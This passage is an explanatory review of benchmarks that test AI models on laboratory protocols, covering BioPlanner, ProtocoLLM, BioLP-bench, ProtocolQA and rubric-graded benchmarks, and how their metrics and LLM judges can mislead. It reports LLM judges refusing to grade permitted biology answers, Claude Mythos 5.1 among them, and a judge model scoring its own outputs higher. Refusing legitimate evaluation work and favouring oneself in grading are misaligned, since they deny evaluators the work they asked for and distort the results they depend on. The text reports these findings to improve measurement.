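Finally, a laboratory scientist read each original protocol and its pseudocode line by line. The scientist checked whether the protocol made sense, whether a competent colleague could attempt it from the title and description alone, and whether the pseudocode was accurate. Of the 100 conversions, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed one to three lines edited, and 17 needed more. The most common error was a missing unit, which the automatic check was supposed to catch. The more serious errors were missing details in long technical steps and missing buffer ingredients.

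O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that a language model with an error-checking loop can produce a largely accurate dataset even without human editing. The edit counts support this for most of the protocols, but some conversions needed heavy editing. The 41 edited files averaged 11.8 edited lines, or about 484 in total. The 24 lightly edited files account for at most 72 of these, so the other 17 averaged at least 24 each. That is more than the 17.2 lines in an average protocol's pseudocode, though some edits may have been to function definitions. Without the scientist's edits, roughly one protocol in six would have had a seriously faulty reference. The study also reports no agreement figure for a second reader, so we can't estimate how many errors the scientist missed.

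### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

The results date from 2023 and don't measure current models, but they help show how the metrics behave. The table shows scores without the optional feedback loop, which let a model correct code errors. The model that converted protocols to pseudocode tended to define functions in the order the protocol uses them, so each model was tested with the function list in that order and again with the list shuffled.

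| Model | Function list | Next-step accuracy | Precision of functions | Recall of functions | L_dn (lower is better) | GPT-4 preferred the output to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original order | 65% | 93.4% | 89.9% | 0.498 | 35.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Shuffled | 36.1% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 0.945 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4 | Original order | 70.6% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.396 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | Shuffled | 57.0% | 92.6% | 87.7% | 0.722 | 40.9% |

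Precision is above 90% in every row and differs little between models. This is almost inevitable because the list contains only functions written for that protocol. A program that called each listed function once, in any order, would get 100% precision if the reference used them all.

The order of the functions separates the models better. With the list shuffled, GPT-3.5's distance was 0.945, barely better than the 1.00 it would have got for returning nothing. GPT-4's distance of 0.722 looks clearly better, but its standard deviation over five runs was 0.311, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With the list in its original order, the gap is smaller and varies much less.

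Incomplete answers can also score well on the distance. On shuffled lists, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, got 0.63, better than GPT-4, although its recall was 45.1% against GPT-4's 87.7%. A missing call and a superfluous one each count as one edit, so a model that writes little can beat one that writes a full protocol in a different order. Another Llama-2 result looks like a mistake. With feedback and a shuffled list, the model's recall was 30.4% and its distance 0.56, but by the paper's formulas the distance cannot be lower than 1 minus the recall, or about 0.70, if both figures cover the same outputs.

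An undergraduate in biomedical sciences did the next-step task with shuffled functions, internet access and no time limit. The student picked the right function 54.8% of the time on 32 questions, about the same as GPT-4. A single student is a weak baseline, but the score may also mean that several next steps are often reasonable when only one is marked correct. On function retrieval, where the distractors came from random protocols, the student's precision was 87.5% and GPT-4's was 48.8%.

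The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-4 was given the description and the functions, compared the reference pseudocode with a model's output, and chose the one that fitted the description better. An evaluator that could not tell them apart would choose the output about half the time. GPT-4 chose it in 36% to 44% of cases, so it identified the reference only slightly more often than chance. O'Donoghue and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the outputs were mostly correct or because GPT-4 failed to detect their errors.

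The two scoring methods also disagree about shuffling. When the list was shuffled, GPT-3.5's distance nearly doubled, but GPT-4 preferred its outputs slightly more often (40.9% against 35.6%). That rise could be chance, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points with one comparison for each of 100 protocols. Still, GPT-4's preferences show no sign of the disorder that the distance measured. Either the disorder often didn't matter to the experiment or GPT-4 was a poor judge of order.

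### One protocol in the laboratory

To test whether the pseudocode was useful in practice, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tool for searching BioProt and asked it for a protocol to grow a colony of the bacterium *E. coli* overnight and store it frozen in glycerol. GPT-4 found two relevant protocols, "Overnight Bacterial Batch Culture" and "Glycerol Stock". The researchers extracted the functions from these, and GPT-4 wrote a new protocol using only those functions. GPT-4 also wrote a protocol for growing *Symbiodinium*, an alga that lives in corals, and extracting its DNA. A scientist reviewed both new protocols and judged them accurate and detailed enough for a competent colleague to follow.

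The team ran only the first, because they had no *Symbiodinium* in the laboratory. They followed the model's quantities, froze the cells at −80 °C, thawed them an hour later and spread them on a plate of nutrient agar. Ten hours later, bacteria were growing on the plate, and a control plate without *E. coli* stayed empty.

The run shows that a person could turn the pseudocode into a working experiment, but the experiment is very easy, and a scientist who has done it before can fill gaps without noticing. For example, the protocol adds ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills ordinary *E. coli*, to the broth but does not say to use a resistant strain. An hour in the freezer also doesn't test long-term storage, the purpose of the protocol.

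One successful run is weak evidence of how often such protocols work, since a single trial could succeed even if only one in twenty did. The run also didn't test the metrics, because the new protocol had no reference pseudocode and therefore no score. Testing them would require running a number of high-scoring and low-scoring protocols at the bench to see whether the high scorers worked more often.

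### Where the comparison goes wrong

One of the paper's examples shows several of the weaknesses. The protocol concentrates DNA by adding salt and alcohol, freezing the mixture, spinning it, and drying and redissolving the pellet. The model's output has all eight of the reference's calls in the same order, plus four more in the middle that wash the pellet with ethanol and spin it again. Many laboratories include such a wash to remove leftover salt. By the formulas, recall is 1.00, but precision is 8/12 = 0.67 and L_dn is 4/8 = 0.50. This sensible extra step therefore gives the output a worse distance than GPT-4's average of 0.396.

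Different levels of detail cause the same trouble. In *LabCompiler*, for example, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well of a plate is one operation in the first representation and 17 separate transfers in the second. If a reference had one call for this and an output had 17, the program would count 16 edits for identical work. In function retrieval, a model loses credit for choosing the synonym "Mix" if the reference has "MixSubstance".

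Errors in the conversion end up in the reference, and a correct output then loses points. In the DNA example, the last step of the original protocol says to add water, and a user's note recommends TE buffer instead. The reference pseudocode has only "TE_buffer", so an output that followed the written step would not match it. The published protocol may also be wrong. LabCompiler starts from the premise that code can faithfully carry out an invalid experiment.

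Wrong quantities can lower the score very little. In the yeast example, a temperature of 60 °C instead of 30 °C would kill the yeast but would not affect the scores for the choice and order of functions. The score for argument values would fall, but even if SciBERT gave the two temperatures a similarity of only 0.5, the average over 11 values would drop by less than 0.05. Writing "16 hours" for "overnight" is harmless but could lower the score just as much.

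The model's output for the DNA protocol has a real error of this kind. The original adds a tenth of the sample's volume of 3 M sodium acetate, for a final concentration of about 0.3 M. The output adds the same volume of 0.3 M sodium acetate, for a final concentration of about 0.03 M, which is ten times too dilute. The distance counts four errors for the harmless wash and none for this mistake.

### ProtocoLLM: an LLM judge instead of formulas

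Yi, Lim and Yoon (2024) changed three parts of BioPlanner's design in *ProtoMed-LLM*, a framework also called ProtocoLLM. They objected that BioPlanner gives the same laboratory action different names in different protocols, that people would not always judge a high-scoring protocol to be good, and that the metrics still need manual annotation.

First, they replaced the separate function lists with one fixed list for all protocols. It has 14 laboratory actions, such as "Transfer", "Centrifuge" and "PCR", and three labels for text that fits none of them. Experienced biologists reviewed the list. Second, the tested model sees the full protocol and only has to convert it into pseudocode. This is easier than BioPlanner's task, and it tests reading more than planning. Third, Llama-3, an open model from Meta, compares the result with GPT-4's pseudocode for the same protocol. It rates six criteria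 from 1 to 5: coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance, precision and coverage. The score for a criterion is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

A judge that is 70% sure of a 4 and 30% sure of a 5 gives 4.3.

Yi and colleagues chose Llama-3 as the judge by asking several models to rate their own pseudocode against an identical copy. Llama-3 gave the maximum of 5.00 on every criterion, and GPT-4 gave 4.98 or 4.99. The test shows that a judge recognises a perfect match, but a judge that gave 5 to everything would also pass. Yi and colleagues report no comparison between Llama-3's scores and experts' scores.

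The reference is also less reliable than BioPlanner's. Biologists checked the 300 protocols in the new dataset, BioProt 2.0, but Yi and colleagues describe no line-by-line correction of GPT-4's pseudocode, and they acknowledge that it may not be accurate. To see how much this matters, one can compare their main scores with those from a second test, in which the judge used the original protocol as the reference. These are averages over the six criteria, with the fixed list of actions in both cases:

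| Model | Reference: GPT-4's pseudocode | Reference: the original protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.00 | 4.49 |
| GPT-4o | 4.06 | 4.46 |
| Cohere's Command R+ | 3.94 | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.75 | 4.39 |
| Llama-3 70B | 3.58 | 4.12 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.33 | 3.08 |

GPT-4's lead of almost a full point disappears in the second test, where Command R+ matches it. The first column therefore partly measures how closely a model's pseudocode resembles GPT-4's. Yi and colleagues note that the models' ranking stays broadly similar, which is true of the lower-ranked models.

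The judge's scores and the formulas' scores also differed on the effect of the fixed list of actions. For 10 of the 11 models other than GPT-4, the judge's average score was lower with the list than without it. With the list, argument values were closer to the reference for 10 of the 11 according to SciBERTscore, but function order was worse for all 11.

### Uses and criticism since 2025

Later work has kept BioPlanner's split of a protocol into actions and details but changed how differences are counted. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score to train a model called Thoth, because an LLM judge would cost too much to run at every training step. Each step of a protocol has one action, the objects it acts on and its parameters. The score gives credit for order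 only if the two sequences of actions are identical or one contains the other in the same order, so it allows for omitted or repeated steps. The program compares parameters only when the objects overlap by at least half, and gives parameters half the weight of objects.

This rule would accept the order of steps in the DNA protocol with the extra wash. But the total score is a product of factors, and one depends on the number of steps. That factor falls to zero when the output's number of steps differs from the reference's by M or more, where M is 0.6 times the reference's number of steps, rounded down. The reference has eight steps, so M is 4. The output has four extra steps, so its total score would be 0.

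In *ProtoAct*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that pseudocode is too vague for controlling robots because it does not fully specify which physical action to perform, when to start it and how it depends on the state of the experiment. They keep most of BioPlanner's metrics but build the reference by hand. Annotators wrote 962 action calls for 22 cell-culture protocols, about 44 per protocol, and people with laboratory experience reviewed them. Seven models then converted 20 of the protocols from their full text. GPT-5.3 had the best order score, an L_dn of 0.09, and the worst model had 0.17. The standard deviations are around 0.10, so the test barely separates the models. The task also differs from BioPlanner's, so 0.09 does not mean that models now plan protocols four times as well as GPT-4 did.

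Most of the newer benchmarks for writing or changing protocols score free text instead. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as present if its vector is similar enough to that of a reference step, and *BenchBench-Protocol* has an LLM judge apply rubrics to each answer. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) gives generated protocols up to 100 points, including 30 for accurate content and 10 for procedural detail. Brueckner and colleagues say that BenchBench-Protocol and their own K-Bench give up a clean reference answer to get closer to real scientific work.

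Some of this work also adds the expert check that BioPlanner's metrics lacked. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) scores its system, ProtoPilot, on 294 protocol-writing tasks with an automated rubric. Three laboratory scientists then ranked the outputs of seven systems on 34 requests without knowing which system wrote each one. They ranked ProtoPilot first 70.6% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance. ProtoPilot also had the highest rubric score, so the experts and the rubric clearly agreed on the best system. This agreement doesn't show whether the rubric ranked the other six systems correctly, or whether the winning protocols would have worked in the lab.

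## BioLP-bench: a language model grades whether an inserted error was found

BioPlanner's metrics are limited because a good protocol can differ from the reference in many ways. BioLP-bench avoids this problem by testing only whether a model can find one fatal mistake in a common laboratory protocol. Igor Ivanov, who created the benchmark, inserted the mistake along with some harmless changes. The model describes the mistake in its own words, and an LLM judge compares the answer with the inserted mistake. The score is the share of answers that match.

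According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR (copying a stretch of DNA), ELISA (detecting a substance with antibodies) and DNA sequencing. Meta's confidence intervals also give a rough idea of the size of the test. For a score p with a 95% interval of ±w, the number of independent answers is about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / w²

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% ± 3.1 points, which implies a sample size of about 750. The same calculation gives 760 to 795 for the other three models in Meta's table. Meta pooled repeated runs, so the number of different test cases may be smaller.

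### Why a planted mistake is easier to mark

The judge in BioLP-bench only has to decide whether two short descriptions refer to the same mistake, which it can do without being able to find the mistake itself. Grading a protocol that a model has written from scratch is harder because the judge has to work out whether the experiment would succeed, which is difficult even for a scientist.

Take a classroom recipe for getting DNA out of strawberries, altered in the style of BioLP-bench:

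| Step | Original | Altered version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mash three strawberries in a bag. | Same | |
| 2 | Add 50 mL of water with a little washing-up liquid and salt. | Same | |
| 3 | Squeeze the bag for two minutes. | Squeeze the bag for three minutes. | Harmless |
| 4 | Strain through a coffee filter. | Strain through a fine cloth. | Harmless |
| 5 | Pour ice-cold alcohol gently on top. | Pour ice-cold water gently on top. | No DNA appears |
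| 6 | Lift out the white strands of DNA. | Same | |

DNA dissolves in water but clumps together in strong alcohol, so the altered recipe leaves nothing to lift out. The reference answer would be "Step 5 uses water instead of alcohol, so the DNA stays dissolved." Here are three possible outputs:

| Output | Match? |
|---|---|
| "The liquid in step 5 should be alcohol. DNA won't come out of solution in water." | Clear match |
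| "Three minutes of squeezing in step 3 will shred the DNA." | Clear miss |
| "Step 5 is the problem. The liquid must go in more slowly, so that it forms a separate layer." | Borderline |

The borderline output names the right step but gives the wrong reason, and following its advice would still yield no DNA. Whether it should pass depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Meta describes the task as identifying the mistake, while xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes it as finding and correcting it. The output might pass under Meta's description but would fail under xAI's. The judge's prompt needs a rule for such cases, and another for outputs that hedge by naming several steps. Otherwise the judge may pass an answer in one run and fail it in the next.

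The harmless changes stop a model from succeeding just by noticing what looks unusual. A model that knows the standard strawberry recipe could spot all three changes, but if it had to guess which one mattered, it would be right a third of the time. With h harmless changes, this strategy scores 1/(h + 1).

A lenient judge inflates low scores more than high ones. Suppose a model finds the mistake in 10% of cases, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the wrong answers. The model's measured score is then 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14.5%, almost one and a half times its true score. A model that finds the mistake in 47% of cases would gain only 2.7 points from the same judge, so leniency makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller.

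### What the human baseline means

People with biological training scored about 38% on BioLP-bench, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, scored 36%. The similar scores don't necessarily mean that the model matched human experts, because the people tested were graduate students. Ivanov has said that he chose them because of his limited budget, and that he isn't sure they are comparable to the PhD-level scientists who provided the baseline for ProtocolQA, a similar test.

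Even a well-trained biologist is unlikely to have done all 11 techniques. A student who runs PCR every week may never have done an ELISA, and would have to reason from general knowledge. xAI similarly thinks the baselines in its model card probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's subject. The 38% is best read as the score of a trained biologist on mostly unfamiliar protocols. A model that scores higher would not necessarily outperform a biologist who has experience with the protocol.

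### The comparison with ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. It also uses published protocols with an altered or missing step. Each question describes a hypothetical result of the flawed protocol, and the model chooses the change that would fix it. Because the answer is a letter, the benchmark needs no judge. For the strawberry recipe, a question might be: "You see no white strands at the end. Should you (a) squeeze for longer, (b) use alcohol in step 5, or (c) add more strawberries?"

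The table below compares scores on the two tests. The last column estimates how often the test-taker knew the answer, assuming every question has four options and anyone who doesn't know picks at random. For a score s, the estimate is (s − 0.25) / 0.75. The Grok scores are from xAI's card, and the others date from 2024.

| Test-taker | BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA | ProtocolQA, corrected for guessing |
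|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 38% | 79% | 72% |
| o1-preview | 36% | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 53% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 7.1% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 76% | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 37% | 79% | 72% |

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the gap, since the human baseline on ProtocolQA is still almost twice as high as on BioLP-bench after the correction. Multiple-choice options also help in other ways. Someone who would never have thought of the alcohol may recognise it in a list of options. FutureHouse acknowledged that good wrong options are hard to write, and advised checking the results by marking open answers by hand. ProtocolQA also describes what went wrong, which narrows the search, while BioLP-bench adds harmless changes as distractions. The protocols and the human experts differ as well, so the scores can't show how much of the gap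 comes from the format and how much from harder questions.

Ivanov's more serious worry is that the two tests may not measure the same ability. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only five points apart on ProtocolQA, yet GPT-4o found more than twice as many mistakes on BioLP-bench. Chance could account for some of this discrepancy. Meta counts only 82 questions in ProtocolQA, so the 95% interval for a five-point difference runs from about −10 to +20 points. ProtocolQA could easily have missed a real difference between the two models.

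Meta's own results support Ivanov's worry better. Meta also tested its four models on a private set of 400 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, based on 60 protocols written by experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 51.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 50.3%, with intervals of just under five points either way. On BioLP-bench, Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5% and gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0%. Two models that do about equally well on multiple-choice questions can therefore differ by a factor of two when they have to find a mistake unaided, though some of the difference may come from the different protocols used in the two tests.

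### The newest scores

Many of the published scores come from safety assessments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, ran BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA together, on the grounds that a model that can troubleshoot protocols might help unskilled people carry out dangerous work. The main recent scores on BioLP-bench are:

| Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
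| Grok 4 | 47% | xAI, November 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 37% | xAI, November 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | Meta, May 2026 |
| Code World Model | 17.7% | Meta, May 2026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% | Meta, May 2026 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% | Meta, May 2026 |

These are all models from 2025, and current models may do much better. The ten-point drop from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 Thinking is hard to explain. If xAI marked about as many answers as Meta did, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Grok 4.1 Thinking may be worse at this task, although it did slightly better than Grok 4 on ProtocolQA. Or the two models may have been tested with different judges or settings, since xAI describes the benchmark only as "model-graded" and doesn't name the judge. A change of judge couldn't explain a drop on a multiple-choice test.

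xAI has since stopped reporting BioLP-bench. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has only the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, on which Grok 4.20 scored 79%, the same as the human baseline. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has an open-ended version of ProtocolQA in which the model must name the single most important mistake in a protocol. This is close to the BioLP-bench task. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%.

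Those scores are much higher than any on BioLP-bench, so requiring free-text answers doesn't by itself keep newer models' scores low. But the models, the questions and possibly the marking also differ, and xAI doesn't explain how it marked the answers. The drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 may not mean much either, because the two percentages fit 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108. Between the same two models, the score on xAI's multiple-choice questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning rose from 71.1% to 80.7%.

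### When a model finds a flaw that nobody planted

The judge grades each test case against one reference answer, the planted mistake, which works only if the rest of the protocol is sound. Suppose the published strawberry recipe already had a misprint in step 2, with 500 mL of water instead of 50 mL. The extract would be about ten times too dilute, and there might be no visible strands even with alcohol. A model that named step 2 would have found a real reason for the experiment to fail, but the judge would mark it wrong because the answer doesn't match "water instead of alcohol."

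Such flaws are probably not rare, since scientists often have to adjust a published protocol before it works for them. A change that the benchmark's author considers harmless can also make the protocol fail in some laboratories. In both cases, a knowledgeable answer gets no credit.

Grading only for the inserted error mostly penalizes the best test-takers. If 10% of the protocols contain a second real flaw, and a strong model names that flaw instead of the inserted one half the time, it loses five percentage points for correct answers. A weak model that finds neither flaw loses no points this way. Some of the graduate students' answers that were marked wrong may also have been correct. In a safety assessment, this error is in the dangerous direction because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

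A judge told to accept any genuine flaw would have to determine whether each proposed flaw would ruin the experiment. Checking a flaw is easier than finding one, but it still takes much of the knowledge that the benchmark tests. A judge without that knowledge could accept a confident argument that a harmless change is a flaw.

An expert who reads the answers marked wrong can tell whether the judge misread a correct answer, the model found an unplanted flaw, or the model was mistaken. Reading some of the answers marked right would also catch outputs that name the correct step for the wrong reason. The work is manageable for one model. At Grok 4's score of 47%, about 410 of 770 answers would be marked wrong, and an expert spending five minutes on each would need about 34 hours. Repeating this for every new model would soon become expensive.

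But when several models name the same step where no error was inserted, an expert can settle the question for all of them with one check. If the flaw is real, the benchmark's makers can repair the protocol, or add the flaw to the reference answer and run the judge again on the stored outputs. BioASQ's experts similarly update the reference lists with articles that the systems found.

Experts can also look for these problems before any model is evaluated, as LabCompiler's reviewers did when they checked whether the labels on inserted errors matched the defects. For *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, expert contractors drafted, revised and validated the tasks over several rounds, checking among other things that each question could be answered.

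An expert reading a protocol may suspect that a step will fail without being sure. Somebody could test the strawberry recipe in 15 minutes, but if a protocol takes a week to run, it may make more sense to drop the test case.

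## Rubrics written by experts and applied by language models

The judge in BioLP-bench compares each answer with a single fact, the planted mistake. But most requests that scientists make of AI systems need answers with several parts, some more important than others. To score such answers, several life-science benchmarks published in 2026 give each question its own expert-approved rubric, which an LLM judge applies to every output.

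According to Brueckner and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 set of 5,000 health conversations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts write grading guidance for long scientific tasks so that it can score the answers automatically, quickly and at little cost.

The main attraction of this method is that it saves expert time. *BenchBench-Protocol* has 149 questions, and nine models answered each one ten times, which makes 13,410 outputs. If an expert needed five minutes per output, reading them all would take about 1,120 hours. If writing and reviewing a rubric took four hours of expert time, the rubrics would take about 600 hours. A tenth model would add 124 hours of reading if experts scored the outputs, but no expert time if a language model applied the rubrics. At these invented rates, rubrics take less expert time once a question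 has more than 48 outputs.

LLM judging costs little by comparison. K-Bench spent $997 on 4,806 assessments by LLM judges, about 21 cents each, even though the judges opened the files each model had produced.

### From a rubric to a score

A scientist using the yeast protocol from the discussion of BioPlanner might ask, "I need 500 mL of this culture, not 5 mL. What should I change?" A model might answer, "Grow the 5 mL culture overnight as written. The next day, pour it into 500 mL of broth in a larger flask and shake it at 30 °C overnight."

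An invented rubric for this question has four criteria. The judge scores each one 0 (missing or wrong), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met), and each criterion's weight reflects how much it matters.

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the large culture from a small one, not from a single colony | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Uses a flask of at least 2 litres, so that the yeast gets enough air | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
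| Measures the density during growth, because the timing will change | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Keeps the temperature at 30 °C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 10 | 16 |

For marks s and weights w, the normalized score is:

score = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w × 2)

The score here is 10/16 = 62.5%. The answer gets only partial credit for the flask because it doesn't give a size. A more lenient judge might accept "a larger flask" and give it a 2, which would raise the score to 12/16 = 75%. With a pass mark of 70%, as in *LifeSciBench*, that one judgement would decide whether the answer passed.

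Benchling uses this three-point scale in *BenchBench-Protocol* because it expects an LLM judge to be more consistent with a few coarse options than with a wide range of numbers. It also shows the judge one criterion at a time, so that a good impression on one is less likely to influence the score on the next.

### BenchBench-Protocol: questions taken from real changes

Scientists keep their protocols on Benchling's platform and often adapt published ones for their own experiments. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, the company compared 96 published protocols with versions that contributors had changed. Each difference reflects a decision somebody made for a real experiment. Benchling turned these differences into questions, phrased as a scientist would ask an assistant, and into rubrics that cover the change and its effects on later steps. The paper doesn't specify whether people or a model wrote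 the first drafts.

At least two reviewers, each with a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years' experience as a scientist, then assessed each task independently. They rated the question's relevance and scientific soundness, the rubric's accuracy and depth of reasoning, and the task as a whole. Benchling kept only tasks rated "Very Strong" or "Excellent" on everything except depth of reasoning, which did not affect selection. It also chose tasks for their difficulty, so models' scores may understate how well they handle routine adjustments.

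Each model received the question, the published protocol and internet access. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, graded the answers without access to the internet or other tools. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, came first with 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

Refusals and answers in the wrong format scored zero, which affects the lower half of the ranking. GLM 5.2 gave no valid answer in 12.1% of its attempts and averaged 36.9% overall. Its valid answers averaged about 42%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's 41.3%, but Luna had no invalid answers and ranked three places higher.

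The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 56.8% to 61.5%. Bootstrapping calculates such an interval by drawing 96 protocols at random from the full set of 96, allowing repeats, and averaging the scores on all their questions. Repeating this many times gives a set of averages, and the middle 95% of them forms the interval.

Benchling resamples protocols instead of questions because a model that misunderstands a protocol will probably do badly on both questions about it, so the second question adds less information than a question about a new protocol. With about 1.55 questions per protocol and a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the same protocol, the correct confidence interval would be about 13% wider than one that treated all 149 questions as independent.

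The interval leaves out errors by the judge, which could be larger. Benchling had Claude Opus 5 mark the answers to 20 of the tasks again, using the same instructions, and reports the results in an appendix. The two judges gave identical marks 81.2% of the time and were within one level of each other 99.95% of the time. On a three-point scale, the second figure only means that one judge almost never gave 0 where the other gave 2.

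| Model scored | Terra as judge | Opus as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0% | 65.6% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6% | 54.9% | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5% | 51.3% | +4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.2% | 49.8% | +6.6 |
| All nine models | 41.4% | 47.1% | +5.7 |

Benchling's main text reports no significant differences between the two judges' scores, but in the appendix the 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero for all nine models. Changing the judge raised Claude Opus 5's score by more than four times the half-width of its published interval (about 2.4 points). The order of the models barely changed, with the same five at the top and two swaps between neighbours lower down. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the percentages.

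No person marked the answers, so the appendix can't show which judge's marks were closer to an expert's. Two models could also agree because they misread a criterion in the same way. RAND lists disagreement with experts as a known weakness of LLM judges, particularly in specialised scientific fields.

Benchling also calculates the score a model would get if someone picked the best of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 5 rises to 75.3% on this measure, and Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the rise must come from the judge's inconsistency, because an attempt that the judge happens to score too high is more likely to be picked as the best.

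### Who wrote the criteria, who scored, and who checked

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can plan molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that cells can copy. It uses an LLM judge for only ten of its 65 tasks. The table compares it with the other four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Who scored | Who checked the scorer |
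|---|---|---|---|
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Benchling, with at least two expert reviewers per task | GPT-5.6 Terra, a contestant | Claude Opus 5, a contestant, on 20 tasks |
| *LifeSciBench* | 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience | An automated grader that OpenAI does not name | Experts, on a sample; no figures in the paper |
| *LABBench2* | Mostly contracted experts, who wrote questions and reference answers | An LLM judge; fixed programs for DNA tasks | No comparison with people reported |
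| *BenchBench-Cloning* | The benchmark's makers, from notebooks and published studies | A simulator and fixed checks; also GPT-6 Astra, a contestant, on ten tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1, a contestant; manual review of 48 submissions |
| K-Bench | The company K-Dense, one rubric for all tasks | Three LLM judges, two of them contestants | The judges, against each other |

Only *LifeSciBench* had experts score outputs to check the grader. OpenAI put most of its expert effort into the questions and rubrics. Each of the 750 tasks went through at least two rounds of expert review, and the 19,020 criteria followed written rules. For example, a criterion should cover a single claim, and the judge should be able to tell from the response alone whether it is met. Reviewers also checked that each rubric required only what the question asked for.

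Another 453 scientists, who had not written any tasks, then rated the finished ones. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports more than 96% agreement on each of four points, such as whether a task was realistic and scientifically grounded. These ratings are evidence that the questions are good, but they don't measure how accurately the grader applied the rubrics.

To check the automated grader, OpenAI had independent experts score a varied sample of outputs with the same rubrics, then compared their scores and pass decisions with the grader's. This is the right kind of check, but the paper mentions a correlation, an average error and a pass/fail agreement rate without giving any of the three numbers. They matter because a slightly more lenient or stricter grader could change the pass rate noticeably. The best model, OpenAI's own GPT-Rosalind, passed only 36.1% of tasks, and for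 109 tasks it earned at least half the rubric credit while passing fewer than one attempt in five.

LABBench2 mostly compares open answers with a reference answer instead of a weighted rubric. In June 2026, GPT-5.2 was re-tested on a separate implementation maintained by Generality Labs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. All six results were within one standard error of the originals. On protocol troubleshooting, for example, the model scored 44.7%, compared with 41.6% originally. The test is therefore repeatable, although both runs could share the same marking errors.

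Judges may also refuse to mark biology answers. In the June re-test, the judge declined 9 of 168 literature questions and 2 of 125 protocol questions, and the evaluators left these out of the score. When Sivakumar and colleagues asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to mark 450 cloning designs a second time, it declined 63 under its safety policy. The remaining scores could be biased if the refused answers are better or worse than average.

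Fixed programs avoid refusals but make other mistakes. Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed 48 of the 600 construct designs that models submitted at their highest effort settings, and found that 27 should have passed the fixed checks. Rewriting the model's record of its plan, without changing any values, was enough for 17 of these to pass.

### When the judge is also a contestant

K-Bench gives the clearest measurement of how a judge treats its own work. Its three judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-max, and the first two were also among the nine models being tested. Brueckner and colleagues removed the models' names from everything the judges saw, but a judge could still recognise a writing style. They calculated each judge's self-preference as follows:

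self-preference = (judge's average for itself − judge's average for the others) − (peers' average for that model − peers' average for the others)

Subtracting the peers' scores removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the model's actual quality. This gives (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 0.83 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the pooled ranking, 0.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, so its self-preference was about twice its lead. The other two judges put Claude Opus 5 first. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked a model from its own family, GPT-5.6 Luna, second, while the other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues couldn't tell whether it recognised the family style or judged Luna's work to be better.

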